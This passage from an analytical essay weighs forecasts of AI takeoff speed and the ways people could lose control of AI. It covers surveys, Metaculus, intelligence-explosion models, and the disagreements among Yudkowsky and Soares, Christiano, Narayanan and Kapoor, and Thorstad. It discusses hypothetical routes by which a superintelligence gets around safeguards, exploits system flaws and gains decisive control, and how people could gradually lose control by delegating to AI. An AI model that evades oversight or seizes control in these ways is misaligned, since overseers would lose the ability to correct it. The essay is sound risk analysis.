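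Adding up the routes' probabilities can overstate the total risk. If six routes each had a 3 per cent chance, the sum would be 18 per cent. But if all six needed the same nearly superhuman model, and there were only a 5 per cent chance that anyone had one, the chance that at least one route succeeded could not be more than 5 per cent. Most of the routes share this precondition, so the total risk depends largely on how close the best models are to superhuman ability.

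### Forecasts of takeoff speed

Published forecasts are of limited help here because most of them predict when powerful AI will arrive or assume that AI does AI research.

AI Impacts published its latest survey of AI researchers in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 1,580 respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, the 50 per cent date was 2098. The 56-year gap between answers to such similar questions is a good reason to distrust both dates. Only about 10 per cent of the researchers invited replied, and people at frontier developers were probably under-represented.

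The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. This figure covers every route and any speed. AI Impacts asked about an "intelligence explosion" in its 2023 survey, but that question was about self-improvement.

A question about takeoff speed on Metaculus, a forecasting site, uses Christiano's test of whether the world's output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still fail this test if it had little effect on the economy until shortly before it became transformative. The question doesn't cover what causes the takeoff, and neither answer would show whether the decisive change took a month.

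*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent estimate. Its writers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper estimates that if AI took over all AI research, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This assumes that each gain in research effort would continue to produce as much progress as past data suggest, and that nothing else would slow the research.

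Even at that speed, a month would bring only about ten months of progress at today's rate. That might be enough for a system already close to superhuman to become superhuman, but probably not for one at ordinary human level. Chan and colleagues also name delays that automating research might not remove, such as training runs of three months or more. They stress that the evidence is preliminary.

Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast allows for a faster transition. Astral Codex Ten reports that he expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs to all of them, and then another 1 to 12 months to become superintelligent. The low end of that range fits within a month. But he expected this speed mainly because AI workers would increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold, so the range is weak evidence of how fast the transition would be if they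 did no such research.

Self-improvement might not accelerate at all. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, defines a software-driven explosion as self-sustaining acceleration with a fixed supply of chips and human labour. An explosion happened in 49 per cent of his simulations. He finds that AI must both learn to do more research tasks and become cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do, and that progress on one can't replace progress on the other. Recent progress on cost is close to the minimum needed. The result is about whether an explosion happens, and one could still take years.

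None of these forecasts excludes self-improvement, so none gives a probability for the other routes alone. The survey and the Metaculus question cover all causes together, while the other three forecasts are about AI research by AI. Anyone who quotes a published number for a one-month transition without self-improvement is almost certainly misapplying it.

### Where the main positions disagree

Disagreements about AI risk are mostly about how things work and what will happen. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract guests' arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about current facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, agree about the present state of the technology but disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Podcast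 guests aren't a representative sample, but both questions matter for every route to a one-month transition.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. They think that once the first condition in the chain holds, the rest will follow, because a mind so far beyond ours would get around our safeguards in ways we can't foresee. On this view, the number of days matters only because it limits how long people have to stop the system from being created.

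One premise that would support such a view is that every complex system has some flaw that leads to decisive control, and that a superintelligence will find it. Luuk answers that the AI also needs the access to exploit the flaw and must act before defenders respond. He concedes that if the premise is true anyway, restricting what an AI can do is ultimately futile, and people have to rely on giving it the right aims. The hacking results of 2026 make the premise more believable for software. They are much weaker evidence for it in the case of a data centre whose owners can cut the power and know that they need to.

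The continuous progress that Christiano expects could still be fast by ordinary standards. A comment under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, puts the chance of a fast takeoff by Metaculus's test at 40 to 50 per cent, mostly from cases that only narrowly meet the test. It puts the chance of a jump that skips the intermediate stages at under 10 per cent, though that figure depends on the definition.

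Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His view fits the safeguard routes well, because capability could grow steadily for years and people could still lose control suddenly by giving one model too much access.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more sceptical. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly and learn from using it. They also think that people can control powerful AI with familiar measures, such as monitoring, audits and strict limits on access. Slow adoption is a good argument against a rapid industrial transformation, but a weaker one against a loss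 of control inside a developer, where a new model can be in use on thousands of chips long before any customer adopts it. Their optimism also depends on the control measures staying in place, and a company or government could remove them in a crisis.

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Luuk groups him with sceptics who find too little support for the assumption of rapidly accelerating growth. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, that bottlenecks slow progress, and that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources invested in it. These points weaken the case for the sudden discovery of a better method, and they suggest that ten times as many chips would bring much less than ten times the ability. They have little bearing on a decision to lift safeguards, which requires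 no growth in intelligence or resources.

Much of the disagreement is about different steps. Thorstad doubts that a superhuman system would appear quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would quickly gain control. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about what it would do after that. Someone can consistently agree with Thorstad that an intelligence explosion is unlikely and still worry that people will hand too much control to a system that took years to build.

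### Catastrophe without a sudden jump

A catastrophe may not require any fast step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how people could gradually lose influence over their own future by letting AI make more and more important decisions. Handing over each decision might look sensible, because the AI does the job faster or better. Eventually, people might no longer have the skills or institutions to take the decisions back. This could happen without any attack, and most people might be well off.

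People who delegate to a system can keep the right to overrule it, maintain alternatives to it, and change the arrangement if it works badly. If they do lose control, the loss is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. Permanence is hard to establish in advance, because people have often recovered lost freedoms, though never from something more capable than themselves.

A low chance of a one-month transition is therefore compatible with a high chance of catastrophe over a longer period. Gradual delegation would also make a sudden loss of control easier. If an army already lets AI choose targets and defend its networks, with an officer approving each decision, it could lose control in a crisis just by dropping the approval step. That change would take a day, but it would be so dangerous only because of the powers people had handed over in earlier years.
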